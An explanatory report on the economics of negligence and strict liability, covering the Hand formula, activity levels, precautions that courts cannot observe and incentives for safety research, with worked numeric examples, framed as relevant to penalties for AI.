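# Strict Liability, Unobservable Precautions and Activity Levels, and What They Mean for Penalties on AI

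## Negligence, strict liability and the basic accident model

Accident law determines when a person who suffers harm can collect money from the person who caused it. Economists who study this law treat the payments mainly as incentives, and they compare liability rules by how much people do to avoid harming others under each one. The legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Richard Posner began this work around 1970, largely in prose, and economists soon expressed it mathematically.

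Accident law has two main rules of liability, negligence and strict liability, which differ in what an evaluator (a court, a regulator, or anyone else who decides what a party must pay or suffer) needs to know. Negligence requires the evaluator to know what good conduct is. Under certain conditions, strict liability can get someone to behave well even if the evaluator lacks that knowledge. This difference matters in court when an accident involves a technology or trade that judges do not understand. It matters even more to a regulator of AI developers, or to someone who trains an AI system by penalising its mistakes, because good conduct there is hard to write down at all.

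*Economic Analysis of Alternative Standards of Liability in Accident Law*, a Harvard teaching essay, uses the example of a house with a fireplace. There is a 1% chance that a spark from the chimney will set a roof on fire and do $10,000 of damage, so the expected harm (the probability of the accident multiplied by the size of the harm) is $100. A device that catches sparks would remove this risk for $80. If the roof at risk is the owner's own, a sensible owner will buy the device without any legal incentive, and would rightly turn down one that cost $200. If the wind carries the sparks to a neighbour's roof instead, the device is still worth its price to the two households taken together, but the owner would bear the whole cost and the neighbour would get the whole benefit. An owner who faces no legal consequences will therefore not buy it.

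Economists call the owner the injurer, the party whose activity creates the risk, and the neighbour the victim, the party who bears any resulting harm. The spark catcher is a precaution. Economists use "precaution" and "care" interchangeably for anything an injurer does, at a cost, that makes each unit of its activity less dangerous.

Either rule can give the owner a reason to buy the spark catcher. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. If the neighbour's roof burns, the owner owes $10,000 whether or not it fitted the spark catcher. Under negligence, an injurer pays only if it took less than due care, which is the level of precaution the court requires. If the court requires a spark catcher, an owner who fitted one owes nothing even if a spark gets past it, and the neighbour bears the loss.

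Negligence is the ordinary rule. *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economic theory (Shavell 2005), describes strict liability as a rule mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives. But when a car hits a pedestrian, American law applies a negligence rule, while German and French law apply strict liability. In *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, Shavell (2002) finds it hard to explain this difference by how dangerous the activity is.

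### The Hand formula

A court that applies negligence must decide how much care is enough. The best-known answer comes from a case about a barge that sank. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, lay in a tier of six barges at a Manhattan pier. Men from a tug, the *Carroll*, readjusted the mooring lines so that the tug could fetch another barge nearby, and the lines failed. The tier drifted downriver until the *Anna C* struck a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole near her bottom. Two nearby tugs with pumps could have kept her afloat, but nobody knew she was leaking because her attendant, the bargee, had gone ashore twenty-one hours earlier.

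In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit had to decide whether a barge's owner was careless because the bargee was absent. Earlier cases had gone both ways, and Hand thought no general rule was possible because the owner's duty depends on three things that vary with place and time. These are the probability P that the barge will break away, the gravity L of the injury if it does, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Liability, Hand wrote, depends on "whether B is less than L multiplied by P". A storm or a crowded harbour raises P, while keeping a bargee aboard adds to B, since a barge "must not be the bargee's prison". Hand put no figure on any of the three. He held only that, in a busy wartime harbour, the owner should have had a bargee aboard during the working hours of daylight unless there was some excuse for the absence. American law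 students now learn the formula as a test for injurers, but Hand used it to reduce a victim's recovery, and the barge's owner had to absorb a third of the loss from the sinking.

P in the Hand formula has to mean the amount by which a precaution lowers the probability of harm, as Weil points out in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*. Read literally, the formula compares the cost of the precaution with the whole expected harm, but few precautions remove a risk entirely. *The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care* (Pandya, 2025) gives the example of a railway whose engines have a 50% chance each year of starting a crop fire that costs $200,000. Spark arresters at $35,000 a year would cut the chance to 30%, which saves $40,000 in expected harm, so a railway without them is negligent. Electrifying the line would prevent every fire, but it would cost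 $200,000 a year to save $100,000, so the railway is not negligent if it doesn't electrify.

Pandya then raises the price of the arresters to $50,000 and adds a $15,000 water tank, which doesn't prevent fires but makes them somewhat smaller. Neither precaution now saves more than it costs on its own. Together, by Pandya's figures, they cost $65,000 and save $89,500, because each makes the other more effective. A court that tests precautions one at a time would miss this and find the railway not negligent.

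Scholars disagree about how far courts reason this way. Wright, in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"*, counts only eleven opinions in which Hand mentioned the test, all between 1938 and 1949, in a judicial career of five decades, and argues that the test almost never explains what courts decide. According to Pandya, judges do not typically instruct juries to apply it either. But the current Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, lists the same three considerations. As quoted in *Breach of Duty*, part of an H2O open casebook, it gives the likelihood of harm, its severity and the burden of precautions as the "primary factors" in judging reasonable care. Economists can make their argument without settling this dispute. They need only suppose that a court *could* set due care by weighing costs against risks, and then ask what injurers would do.

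### Why both rules produce the same care

The simplest model has one injurer, whose only decision is how much to spend on care, x. An accident would cause harm h and happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises, but by less with each additional dollar. Society bears both the cost of care and the expected harm, so the best level of care, m, minimizes their sum, x + p(x)h. At m, the last dollar of care lowers expected harm by exactly one dollar, which is the Hand formula applied to each small increase in care. Spending more than m would make accidents even less likely, but the extra care would cost more than the expected harm it prevented.

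*Toward an Economic Theory of Liability* (Brown 1973) first proved that strict liability and negligence both lead the injurer to m, and Shavell proves it in a few lines.

Under strict liability the injurer spends x on care and, with probability p(x), pays h in damages. Its expected cost is x + p(x)h. This is also the expected social cost, so an injurer that minimises its own cost chooses m, the socially optimal level of care.

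Under negligence, an injurer does best by spending m on care, assuming the court has worked out m and declared it to be due care. Spending more than m is wasteful, since m already frees the injurer from liability. An injurer who spends some amount x below m is negligent and must pay for any harm, so its expected cost is x + p(x)h. By definition, m minimizes that sum, so the careless injurer's expected cost exceeds m + p(m)h, which is at least m, the total cost to an injurer who takes due care.

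A haulage firm illustrates the argument, with invented figures modelled on a table in Shavell. An accident does harm of 100 to a stranger. On each trip, the firm can take no care, moderate care or high care. Under a negligence rule, the court treats moderate care as due care.

| Care per trip | Cost of care | Risk of accident | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Haulier's cost under strict liability | Haulier's cost under negligence |
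|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Moderate | 3 | 4% | 4 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| High | 7 | 2% | 2 | 9 | 9 | 7 |

Moderate care is best for society, with a total cost of 7. It also costs the haulier least in each of the last two columns, so the haulier will choose it under either rule.

Pandya states the Hand formula in terms of each additional unit of precaution. In the table, high care fails that test because moving from moderate to high care costs a further 4 and lowers expected harm by only 2. A court could easily get this wrong by comparing high care with no care at all. High care would then seem to pass, since it costs 7 and lowers expected harm by 8.

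The two rules differ in who bears the residual harm, which is the expected harm that remains when an injurer takes due care. Even with moderate care, the haulier causes on average four accidents in a hundred trips, with harm of 400. The haulier pays for this harm under strict liability, and the victims bear it under negligence. As Shavell notes, if everything works as the model supposes, no court ever finds anyone negligent, whereas strictly liable injurers go on paying for accidents. This affects how one should interpret a penalty, because a negligence judgment implies that the injurer was at fault, while an injurer who did nothing wrong may still have to pay under strict liability.

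A court also needs less information to apply strict liability than to apply negligence. Under strict liability, it has to establish only that the haulier caused the accident and that the harm came to 100. Under negligence, it must also find out what each level of care costs and how much risk each removes, work out that moderate care is best, and discover which level the haulier actually took on the day. Strict liability leaves the calculations in the table to the haulier, who has every reason to get them right. This begins to answer the question about the ignorant evaluator. In this model, a court can induce the right level of care without knowing what that level is, as long as it can recognise the harm, identify who caused it and put a value on it.

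### What the equivalence assumes

The result depends on several suppositions, and some of them are a long way from ordinary life.

The basic model assumes that injurers pay in full, which requires that every victim sues, damages equal the harm, and the injurer has the money. The Harvard essay gives an example in which some victims don't sue. A factory pollutes a stream and costs each of 100 residents $10. A $750 filter would prevent the whole $1,000 of harm, but if only sixty residents can afford to bring a case, the factory expects to pay $600 and doesn't install the filter. The model also assumes that the courts cost nothing to run, whereas Shavell cites estimates that administering the liability system costs a dollar or more for each dollar that reaches a victim.

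The basic model assumes that courts make no mistakes. Under negligence, a court's mistake about due care directly affects how injurers behave. If the court required no care, the haulier would spend nothing on it and victims would bear expected harm of 10 on every trip. If the court demanded high care, the haulier could comply for 7, or take moderate care, be found negligent, and expect to pay the same total in care and damages (3 + 4). If complying cost more than 7, the haulier would take moderate care anyway. Shavell concludes more generally that if the standard is excessive enough, an injurer prefers to be negligent and then behaves as though strictly liable.

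Random mistakes have less predictable effects. In one of Shavell's examples, courts misjudge the injurer's care by one level a third of the time and occasionally by two. Injurers respond by taking more care than is worthwhile, because extra care costs little in that example and makes a mistaken verdict against them less likely. The same error rates would not lead the haulier to abandon moderate care, since high care costs it too much. Errors can also lead to too little care. Weil imagines a $900 precaution that would prevent $1,000 of expected harm. An injurer has reason to take it only if it believes that a court would hold it liable for the omission more than nine times in ten, and few courts are that accurate. More generally, Weil finds that small errors tend to produce too much care and large ones too little.

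The parties are risk-neutral, so they treat a 4% chance of losing 100 the same as a certain loss of 4. Most people would pay more than 4 to avoid that gamble, so the prospect of damages affects them more than the table shows. In the model, injurers also know the risks they run and respond to them rationally.

The last assumption is that only the injurer can affect the risk. This is nearly true when a plane falls on a house or a burst water main floods a basement. It is much less true when a lorry hits a cyclist, because the cyclist can take care too.

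The model also assumes that the haulier makes a single choice, x, and that a court applying negligence judges that choice. An actual haulier also decides how many trips to run, and its drivers decide how often to check their mirrors. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) showed that the two rules have different effects once the injurer makes choices that the court does not judge. Under negligence, a haulier that has met the standard of due care owes nothing, regardless of its other choices, while under strict liability anything that adds to the expected harm adds to what the haulier can expect to pay.

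## Activity level: how much of a risky thing is done

An injurer's activity level is how much of a risky activity they do, such as how many miles a motorist drives or how many trips a haulier makes.

Shavell's 1980 paper starts with motorists who drive with due care but still occasionally hit pedestrians. Under negligence they owe nothing for these accidents, so when deciding whether to drive they consider only what the trip is worth to them. They may set off "on a mere whim", even though every extra mile slightly increases the number of pedestrians hurt. If they had to pay for every pedestrian they hit, they would drive only when a trip was worth more to them than the damages they expected to owe. Shavell credits Posner with the essence of this argument. He added proofs and worked out how the result changes when the victims are strangers, customers or employees of the injurer.

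### The best number of trips

Shavell measures social welfare as the benefit people get from an activity, minus the cost of care and the expected harm. Judging whether people drive too much requires counting the benefit, because a society that cared only about preventing accidents would ban driving.

Let s be the number of trips a haulier makes and u(s) their total benefit to it. Each trip costs x in care and causes expected harm of p(x)h, so society wants

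u(s) − s(x + p(x)h)

to be as large as possible. This is the version in Shavell's 2005 survey, with different letters. The 1980 paper uses a more general formula, in which care can spoil the enjoyment of an activity as well as cost money. Both versions suppose that twice as many trips bring twice the expected harm, and that the victims' own activity is fixed.

The problem splits into two parts. However many trips the haulier makes, each one should cost society as little as possible, so the best level of care is still m, the level that minimises x + p(x)h. With care at m, a trip costs society m + p(m)h, and one more trip is worthwhile if its benefit exceeds that amount. A haulier takes its best-paid jobs first, so each extra trip is worth less than the one before, and at some point the next trip is no longer worth its cost. If u′(s) stands for the benefit of one more trip, the best number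 of trips satisfies

u′(s) = m + p(m)h.

Under strict liability, the haulier keeps the whole benefit of its trips, pays for its care and expects to pay p(x)h in damages on each trip. Its net gain is u(s) − s(x + p(x)h), which is also the net benefit to society. It therefore chooses the level of care and the number of trips that are best for society.

Under negligence, with due care correctly set at m, the haulier takes that much care and never pays damages. Its net gain is u(s) − sm, so it adds trips until u′(s) = m. Because it compares the benefit of a trip with the cost of care alone, it makes too many trips if any harm remains after due care. Its last trip is worth m but costs society m + p(m)h, so society loses the residual harm, p(m)h, on that trip. If nobody is ever liable, the haulier takes no care and adds trips until another would be worth nothing to it.

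Suppose successive trips are worth 12, 9, 6, 4 and 2 to the haulier in the earlier example, after fuel and wages. Moderate care costs 3 per trip and leaves expected harm of 4.

| Trips | Total value | Cost of moderate care | Expected harm | Gain to society (and to a strictly liable haulier) | Haulier's gain under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| 2 | 21 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 15 |
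| 3 | 27 | 9 | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| 4 | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | 19 |
| 5 | 33 | 15 | 20 | −2 | 18 |

A strictly liable haulier expects each trip to cost it 3 + 4 = 7. The second trip is worth 9 and the third only 6, so the haulier makes two trips. The social gain is 12 + 9 − (2 × 7) = 7.

Under negligence a trip costs the haulier only 3, so the haulier also makes the trips worth 6 and 4. Its four trips are worth 31 and cost it 12, so it earns 19. Its victims bear expected harm of 16, which leaves a social gain of 3. The social gain falls from 7 to 3 because the third and fourth trips together are worth 10 but cost society 14.

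With no liability, the haulier makes all five trips and takes no care. The trips are worth 33 and cause expected harm of 5 × 10 = 50, so society loses 17.

Shavell proves that the three regimes always rank in this order when the victims are strangers who cannot affect the risk, but the gaps between them can vary greatly. In the haulier's case, negligence improves on no liability by 20, mainly because the haulier starts taking care, and strict liability adds only another 4.

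The advantage of strict liability over negligence depends on how much harm remains when people take due care. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell 2018) gives the example of a driver for whom the best care costs $50 a trip and leaves expected harm of $70. A trip is worth making only if its benefit exceeds $120, but under negligence the driver will make any trip worth more than $50, because a driver who takes due care isn't liable for the harm. If due care removed nearly all the harm, the two thresholds would be nearly equal and the choice of rule would hardly affect how much people drove.

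Suppose the haulier carries explosives, so that an accident does harm of 300 instead of 100, with the same probabilities as before. High care is now the best level. It costs 7 a trip and reduces expected harm to 6, for a total of 13, compared with 3 + 12 = 15 under moderate care. No trip is worth 13, so a strictly liable haulier makes none. Under negligence, the haulier pays 7 a trip for high care and makes the trips worth 12 and 9. It earns 7 in all, while its victims bear expected harm of 12. Society loses 5, even though the court set due care at the best level and the haulier complied on every trip.

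The law applies strict liability roughly where this reasoning supports it. Shavell (2002) contrasts blasting, which stays dangerous however carefully a firm does it, with mowing a lawn. The second Restatement of Torts, an earlier edition of the summary of American law, likewise listed whether reasonable care could eliminate an activity's risk among the factors for courts to consider. But it did not mention that strict liability might lead people to do less of the activity. Shavell interprets the law as treating the creation of an unusual risk as enough to justify strict liability.

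### Why courts do not set activity levels

Negligence would work as well as strict liability here if courts could make the activity level part of due care. A court could rule that a careful haulier makes at most two trips, and a haulier that made a third would have to pay for any harm. In his 1980 paper, Shavell argues that courts don't do this because they would need to know far more than they need to know to judge care.

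In the haulier's case, the court would need to know what each trip was worth. If the third trip were worth 8 instead of 6, the right number of trips would be three, but the court could not learn this from the lorry, the accident or the victim. Private individuals are harder still, because a court would have to decide how many miles a person ought to drive or, in one of Shavell's later examples, how much pleasure an owner gets from walking a dog. Care is easier to judge. Most people would agree that a dog that snaps at strangers should be on a leash, without asking how much the owner enjoys the walk.

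The court would also have to find out how much of the activity the defendant had done. This requires evidence about the past, such as how many times the owner had walked the dog before it bit someone, whereas evidence about care mostly concerns the moment of the accident. The accident itself does little to show whether the defendant did too much of the activity, because a haulier that makes too many trips is as likely to hit someone on the first, which was well worth making, as on the last.

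Courts sometimes judge an activity as a whole when the answer is obvious. Shavell cites a passage of the second Restatement under which merely using a narrow, badly kept, icy mountain road may be negligent, however well the motorist drives, unless the journey is very useful. A footnote in Shavell's 1980 paper gives another example, the doctrine of "coming to the nuisance", which can count against people who move next to an existing source of smoke or noise and then complain about it. But the current Restatement, as quoted in Shavell's 2018 article, describes negligence claims about an actor's entire activity as uncommon.

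Under strict liability, a court never has to consider what the trips were worth. Only the haulier needs to know the function u(s), and it either knows it already or has good reason to find out. For an evaluator who cannot say what good conduct is, this may be a bigger help than being excused from setting a standard of care. Courts have at least some experience of judging what a reasonable precaution is, but very little basis for judging how much of a lawful activity somebody should want.

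A court applying negligence can partly make up for its ignorance by demanding extra care. Shavell shows that, under fairly weak assumptions, the best standard of due care is higher than m when the court cannot control the activity level. Extra care reduces the harm from each trip and also makes trips more expensive, so the haulier makes fewer of them. Suppose the haulier could take a level of care between moderate and high that costs 5 and leaves expected harm of 2.5. This is wasteful for a single trip, because it costs 2 more than moderate care and prevents only 1.5 more harm. But if the court required it, the haulier would give up the trip worth 4 and make three trips, for a social gain of 27 − 15 − 7.5 = 4.5. That is more than the 3 gained when moderate care is due care, but less than the 7 gained under strict liability. To know how far to raise the standard, the court would need to predict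 which trips the haulier would drop, which again depends on what they are worth.

### Firms whose victims are strangers

When the injurer is a firm, its activity level is its output, which depends partly on how much customers choose to buy at a given price. The two rules lead to different prices, as long as competition keeps the price equal to the firm's cost per unit, including any damages it expects to pay.

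Shavell (2002) gives the example of a product that costs 10 per unit to make and can injure strangers, as petrol does when a tanker explodes on the road. Without care, each unit causes expected harm of 9. Care costing 2 per unit reduces this to 3, so the full cost of a carefully made unit is 10 + 2 + 3 = 15. Five customers each want one unit, and they value it at 40, 20, 17, 13 and 11 respectively.

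| Rule | Price | Units sold | Value to buyers | Cost to society, including harm | Social gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 15 | 3 | 77 | 45 | 32 |
| Negligence | 12 | 4 | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| No liability | 10 | 5 | 101 | 95 | 6 |

Under negligence, the firm takes due care and owes nothing, so the price covers only production and care. The fourth customer pays 12 for a unit worth 13 to them, but the unit costs society 15 because it also causes residual harm of 3. Under strict liability, the price includes that harm and rises to 15, so this customer doesn't buy.

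In Shavell's 1980 paper, taxi drivers who are strictly liable for hitting pedestrians raise their fares by the damages they expect to owe, so passengers take fewer taxis even if they know nothing about the accidents. To get the same result under negligence, a court would have to decide how many taxi rides a city needs. Shavell compares setting permitted levels of production in this way to running a centrally planned economy, and notes that courts never hold firms liable for producing too much.

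Legal scholars had long observed that making firms liable raises their prices and reduces their sales, but they usually compared liability with no liability and seldom noticed that prices are also too low under negligence. Polinsky's *Strict Liability Versus Negligence in a Market Setting* (1980) and Shavell's paper of the same year worked out the comparison between strict liability and negligence.

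Polinsky models an industry of identical firms, such as chemical plants that pollute a lake used for recreation. The damage a firm does depends on its care, not on how much it produces. In the short run the number of firms is fixed, and strict liability and negligence lead to the same price, output and care. A strictly liable firm earns less because it must pay for its pollution, but the payment doesn't grow with its output, so the cost of making another unit is unchanged.

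Strict liability and negligence have different effects in the long run, when firms can enter or leave. Under strict liability, a new firm enters only if it can cover the costs of its production, its care and the damage it will do, while under negligence it has to cover only production and care. As a result, too many firms enter under negligence, and the price falls too low. Each firm also produces less than it should, because a firm with fewer fixed costs to recover can survive at a smaller size.

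Every firm in this industry takes the right amount of care, but there are too many firms, and a court that judges one firm at a time cannot hold any of them responsible for that. Polinsky points out that the same thing happens outside markets when people are free to take up an activity. If individuals must decide whether to drive to a nearby city, too many will go, even if each drives well and makes only one trip. Shavell adds in a footnote, drawing on an early version of Polinsky's work, that including each firm's output in its standard of due care would not be enough. Too many firms would still enter, so the standard would have to cover the whole industry.

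Like Shavell, and for much the same reason, Polinsky finds that courts should demand more than the efficient level of care. Courts can raise the standard only until firms would rather be negligent. At that limit, the price and the number of firms are the same as under strict liability, but every firm spends too much on care. Polinsky shows that in some cases, particularly when the harm is large, a court that has to use negligence does best by setting the standard at that limit.

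### Firms whose victims are customers

If the people at risk are the firm's own customers, they have a reason to buy less of a dangerous product, but whether they do depends on what they know. Shavell uses the "full price" of a product, meaning its shop price plus the harm the customer expects to suffer without compensation.

Suppose the same product injures its buyers instead of strangers, as a water heater might if it burst. If customers know how risky each firm's heaters are, even a firm that faces no liability will take care. A careless firm could charge 10, but its customers would add the expected harm of 9, for a full price of 19. They would prefer a careful firm that charged 12, with expected harm of 3 and a full price of 15. Under strict liability, the shop price would be 15 and customers would bear no loss. Under either liability rule, or with no liability at all, the full price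 is 15 and the three customers who should buy a heater do so.

Suppose instead that customers know how dangerous heaters are on average but can't tell one firm's from another's. Without liability, a firm that spent 2 on care would have to charge more for a heater that looked no safer than its rivals', so no firm takes care. Customers add the expected harm of 9 to the price of 10, and only two of them buy at the full price of 19. Two is the right number of sales for heaters this dangerous, but the social gain is 22, when it could be 32 if firms took care. Either liability rule makes them do so. Negligence also produces the right number of sales, because customers know that the average careful heater carries expected harm of 3 and add this to the price of 12.

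Negligence fails when customers misjudge the average risk. If they think heaters are perfectly safe, the fourth customer pays 12 for a heater worth 13, bears an expected harm of 3, and is worse off. If they overestimate the expected harm at 9, they see a full price of 21, and only the customer who values a heater at 40 buys one. Two others miss a purchase that would have benefited them. Under strict liability these beliefs make no difference, because customers expect compensation for any harm and decide by the price alone.

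Shavell's 1980 results for customers, leaving aside how they use the product once they own it, come to the following.

| What customers know | Strict liability | Negligence | No liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm's risk | Best care and sales | Best care and sales | Best care and sales |
| Only the average risk | Best care and sales | Best care and sales | No care; sales right for the resulting risk |
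| A mistaken average | Best care and sales | Best care, wrong sales | No care, wrong sales |

The pattern is the same for employees, who can insist on higher pay for dangerous work if they know about the danger. Strict liability also falls short when money cannot compensate for the harm. Shavell gives the example of a restaurant whose food might kill someone. Diners who underestimate this risk will eat there too often under any liability rule, because no payment could make up for dying.

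Real customers probably fall into different rows of the table for different goods. Shavell supposes that people understand the risks of hammers and bicycles fairly well, and those of drugs, cars and medical treatment much less. Businesses that buy the same equipment repeatedly should know more than households. We can't rely on the market to fill these gaps. Firms have little reason to advertise their products' dangers, and organisations that test products struggle to pay for the work because their readers pass on the results for free.

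Warranties don't solve the problem either. A firm could in effect choose strict liability by promising to pay for any injury its product caused, but customers who don't know about a risk won't pay extra for protection against it. Shavell gives the example of electric pencil sharpeners that occasionally throw off slivers of wood. If buyers believe this never happens, manufacturers will sell the sharpeners without a warranty for such injuries, have too little reason to prevent the injuries, and sell too many sharpeners.

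All these results for firms assume competition. A firm with market power charges more than its costs and sells too little, and strict liability raises its price further. Polinsky and Rogerson study this case in *Products Liability, Consumer Misperceptions, and Market Power*, where customers underestimate the risk. If the firm has enough market power, negligence is better than strict liability. Under negligence, the firm still takes the right care, and customers buy more because they overlook some of the harm they will have to bear, which offsets part of the shortfall in sales. With still greater market power, no liability at all can be better than negligence, because the extra output may be worth more than the lost care.

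## Precautions that courts cannot see, verify or specify

A court applying negligence fails to account for many precautions, as well as for the number of trips. In his 2018 article, Shavell points out that drivers control their speed for safety and also check their mirrors, scan the road ahead and choose a route. A firm that blasts rock puts up safety barriers, trains its crew and decides how to warn the neighbours. A court may find it fairly easy to judge the speed and the barriers, but it will have more trouble with the rest, for several reasons.

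Some precautions leave no evidence. Shavell's usual example is how often a driver looks in the mirrors. After a collision, nobody can establish how often the driver looked, and even the driver may not know. The same is true of attention in general and of a second look at a gauge. An earlier draft of the article, *A Fundamental Error in the Law of Torts* (Shavell 2018), uses the example of texting while driving. Under strict liability, drivers would generally leave the phone alone because they must pay for any harm they cause, but under negligence many might text because they expect that nobody could prove it.

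Other precautions are easy to see, but it is hard to prove that a careful injurer would have taken them. Suppose a construction firm keeps using an old crane when it could buy a safer one. A court can find out how old the crane is, but to win a negligence case, a victim would need evidence that the firm clearly needed a newer one. Shavell argues that the firm may keep the old crane because it knows how hard such evidence is to produce. A strictly liable firm can't rely on that difficulty, because it will pay for a crane accident whether or not anyone can prove that it needed a replacement. Similarly, a court can learn which road a driver took, but it may know so little about the dangers of the alternatives that any standard would be guesswork.

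A court also can't require a precaution it has never heard of. Shavell mentions a new test that a blasting firm could have used to predict dangers, which the firm may know about even if no judge does. In the extreme case, nobody has invented the precaution yet, and its invention depends on whether anyone will pay for the research.

In this report, a precaution is unobservable if any of these reasons prevents a court from making it part of due care. Lawyers recognized long ago that strict liability avoids this problem. In *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), water from John Rylands's new reservoir burst through an abandoned shaft and ruined Thomas Fletcher's coal mines, and the House of Lords held Rylands liable even though he was not at fault. Discussing the case in 1881, in a passage Shavell quotes, Oliver Wendell Holmes observed that courts can examine people's conduct only in limited detail,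 so the safest way to secure care might be to "throw the risk upon the person who decides what precautions shall be taken".

### A model with seen and unseen care

Suppose an injurer spends x on precautions that a court can see and y on precautions that it can't. The probability of an accident, p(x, y), falls as either amount rises. Society wants the total of care and expected harm,

x + y + p(x, y)h,

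to be as small as possible. Let m and n be the amounts of seen and unseen care that achieve this.

A strictly liable injurer pays for both kinds of care and expects to pay p(x, y)h in damages. Its expected cost is the same sum, so it chooses m and n even if the court does not know that y exists.

Under negligence, the court can demand only seen care. If it sets due care at m, an injurer that spends m on seen care owes nothing, whatever amount y it spends on unseen care. Its total cost is m + y, which is lowest when y is zero. Falling below the standard would cost it more, as in the model with one kind of care. The injurer therefore meets the standard exactly and takes no unseen care. Victims bear the expected harm, which is p(m, 0)h instead of p(m, n)h.

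The haulier example shows how such precautions combine with the activity level. Suppose that before each trip, alone in the yard, the haulier can make an extra check of the lorry. The check takes time worth 1. When the haulier also takes moderate care, the check cuts the risk of an accident from 4% to 2.5%. This reduces expected harm by 1.5, so the check is worth making.

A strictly liable haulier does the check, because a trip then costs it 3 + 1 + 2.5 = 6.5 instead of 7. The third trip is worth only 6, so the haulier still makes two trips, and the social gain rises from 7 to 21 − 13 = 8. Under negligence, the haulier skips the check, because it would pay for the check and strangers would get the benefit. It still makes four trips, so the social gain stays at 3.

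The difference of 5 between 8 and 3 has two parts. Skipping the check wastes 0.5 on each of four trips, or 2 in all. The remaining 3 comes from the third and fourth trips, which are worth 10 together but would cost society 13 even if the haulier did the check.

Care that courts cannot see seldom falls to zero, because people have other reasons to be careful. In his 2005 survey, Shavell suggests that drivers' incentives to drive safely come mainly from fear of being hurt and fear of criminal punishment. A driver who checks the mirrors for their own safety also protects cyclists, but a negligence rule gives the driver no reason to check them more for the cyclists' sake.

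Strict liability has a further limit when the injurer is a firm. A haulage company pays the damages, but its driver has to watch the road, and the company can't see what the driver sees any better than a court can. Liability still gives the company a reason to get its drivers to take care. It can choose drivers with good records, train them, pay bonuses for accident-free years, or fit a camera in the cab. It also knows far more than a judge about which of these will work.

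A court that knows it can't assess some precautions can adjust its standard for the others, but the right adjustment depends on how the two kinds of care interact. If the injurer will set y at zero anyway, the court should choose the x that minimises x + p(x, 0)h, which may be higher or lower than m. A second safety barrier can partly make up for a badly trained blasting crew, so a court that can't judge the training has a reason to require the barrier. But a better mirror is useless to a driver who never looks in it. *Eliciting Multi-Dimensional Care through Liability and Regulation* (Che, 2016) finds that regulation requiring visible care is effective if unseen care complements it, but may be ineffective if unseen care is a substitute, presumably because the injurer cuts back on what nobody checks.

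Courts often have some evidence of care, but it is poor, such as a witness's guess at a lorry's speed. *Minimizing Errors, Maximizing Incentives* (2011) concludes that the law should set harsher standards where evidence about behaviour is noisier. This gives courts a second reason, besides excessive activity, to set a stricter standard than would be right if they could observe everything. A harsher standard does not help with a precaution that leaves no evidence at all.

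### Research into safety

A strictly liable injurer pays for all the harm that existing precautions fail to prevent, so it has a reason to look for new ones. For example, a fleet that makes 1,000 trips a year with moderate care might expect to pay 4,000 in damages. If research produced a sensor that costs 1 per trip to run and cuts the risk from 4% to 2%, the fleet would spend 1,000 more on care each year and pay 2,000 less in damages. The sensor would be worth 1,000 a year to the fleet, and the same amount to society if the number of trips did not change.

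Under negligence, the fleet pays no damages if it takes due care, so the sensor cannot save it any. If courts never hear of the sensor, the fleet gains nothing from it. If they do hear of it and add it to due care, the fleet has to spend another 1,000 a year and is worse off than if nobody had done the research. But a way of taking moderate care for 2 per trip instead of 3 would save the fleet 1,000 a year under either rule. Negligence therefore encourages research into meeting the standard more cheaply, but not into preventing the harm that remains once an injurer has met it.

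Even the cheaper method benefits a party only if the court words its standard in the right way. *Innovative Negligence Rules* (Dari-Mattiacci and Franzoni, 2013) recommends that courts base due care mainly on the safety a party achieves, and less on what it spends. A fleet benefits from finding a cheaper way to reduce its risk if it must keep that risk down to 4%, but not if it must spend 3 per trip. The paper also recommends strict liability where the injurer can adopt a harm-reducing technology, and negligence where the victim can. The published version, *Innovative negligence rules* (2014), deals with technologies whose cost a court cannot verify. Even accurate findings of negligence then cannot lead to the best decision, and the parties may adopt too much new technology or too little. A court can improve matters by deliberately setting due care too high or too low, depending on whether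 the technology reduces or increases expected harm.

These arguments assume that courts weigh costs and risks, but courts also rely heavily on custom. *Torts and Innovation* (Parchomovsky and Stein 2008) argues that this in effect taxes innovators and subsidises people who copy conventional methods. In its example, a physician named Jane invents a new way to stabilise the heads of patients with back injuries from car accidents. The customary treatment permanently injures 5% of patients. Jane's costs the same and injures 2%. Physicians who follow custom may well defeat every lawsuit, while those who use Jane's method may have to compensate every patient it injures. For every hundred patients, Jane's method could therefore lead to two payments and the customary one to none. Under strict liability, the customary treatment would lead to five payments and Jane's still to two, so physicians would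 have a reason to switch.

Rules of evidence add to the problem. Many American states follow the *Frye* doctrine, which excludes expert testimony outside the scientific or technological consensus, so Jane might be unable to show a jury her best evidence. Parchomovsky and Stein expect some inventors to stop before bringing a product to market, and others to settle for small improvements on conventional methods. They suggest that courts either stop giving custom special weight or give worthwhile innovations the same protection as custom.

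Following custom does not always protect an injurer, however. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand refused to accept custom as a defence for tugboat owners whose tugs lacked radio receivers. Landes and Posner, as quoted in *Tort Law as a Public Good* (2016), think Hand was wrong, because the industry would probably have already adopted a safety device worth much more to customers than it costs. That objection is weaker when the victims are strangers, who have no dealings with the industry and can't pay it to be safer. If courts are quick to require useful new devices, a negligence rule can also create a market for them, since every firm in the trade will have to buy them. The inventor is then more likely to be a supplier of safety equipment than an injurer.

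Strict liability doesn't guarantee the right amount of research either, because a firm whose rivals can copy its discoveries counts only the damages that it will save itself. In *Environmental Liability Law and Induced Technical Change*, Endres, Rundshagen and Bertram (2008) find that, in pollution control, this problem affects negligence less than strict liability, as long as the court sets due care close enough to the best level achievable in the circumstances. A demanding standard may push a firm into research that it would otherwise leave to others. But to set such a standard, the court needs to know what level of care is achievable, and strict liability was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

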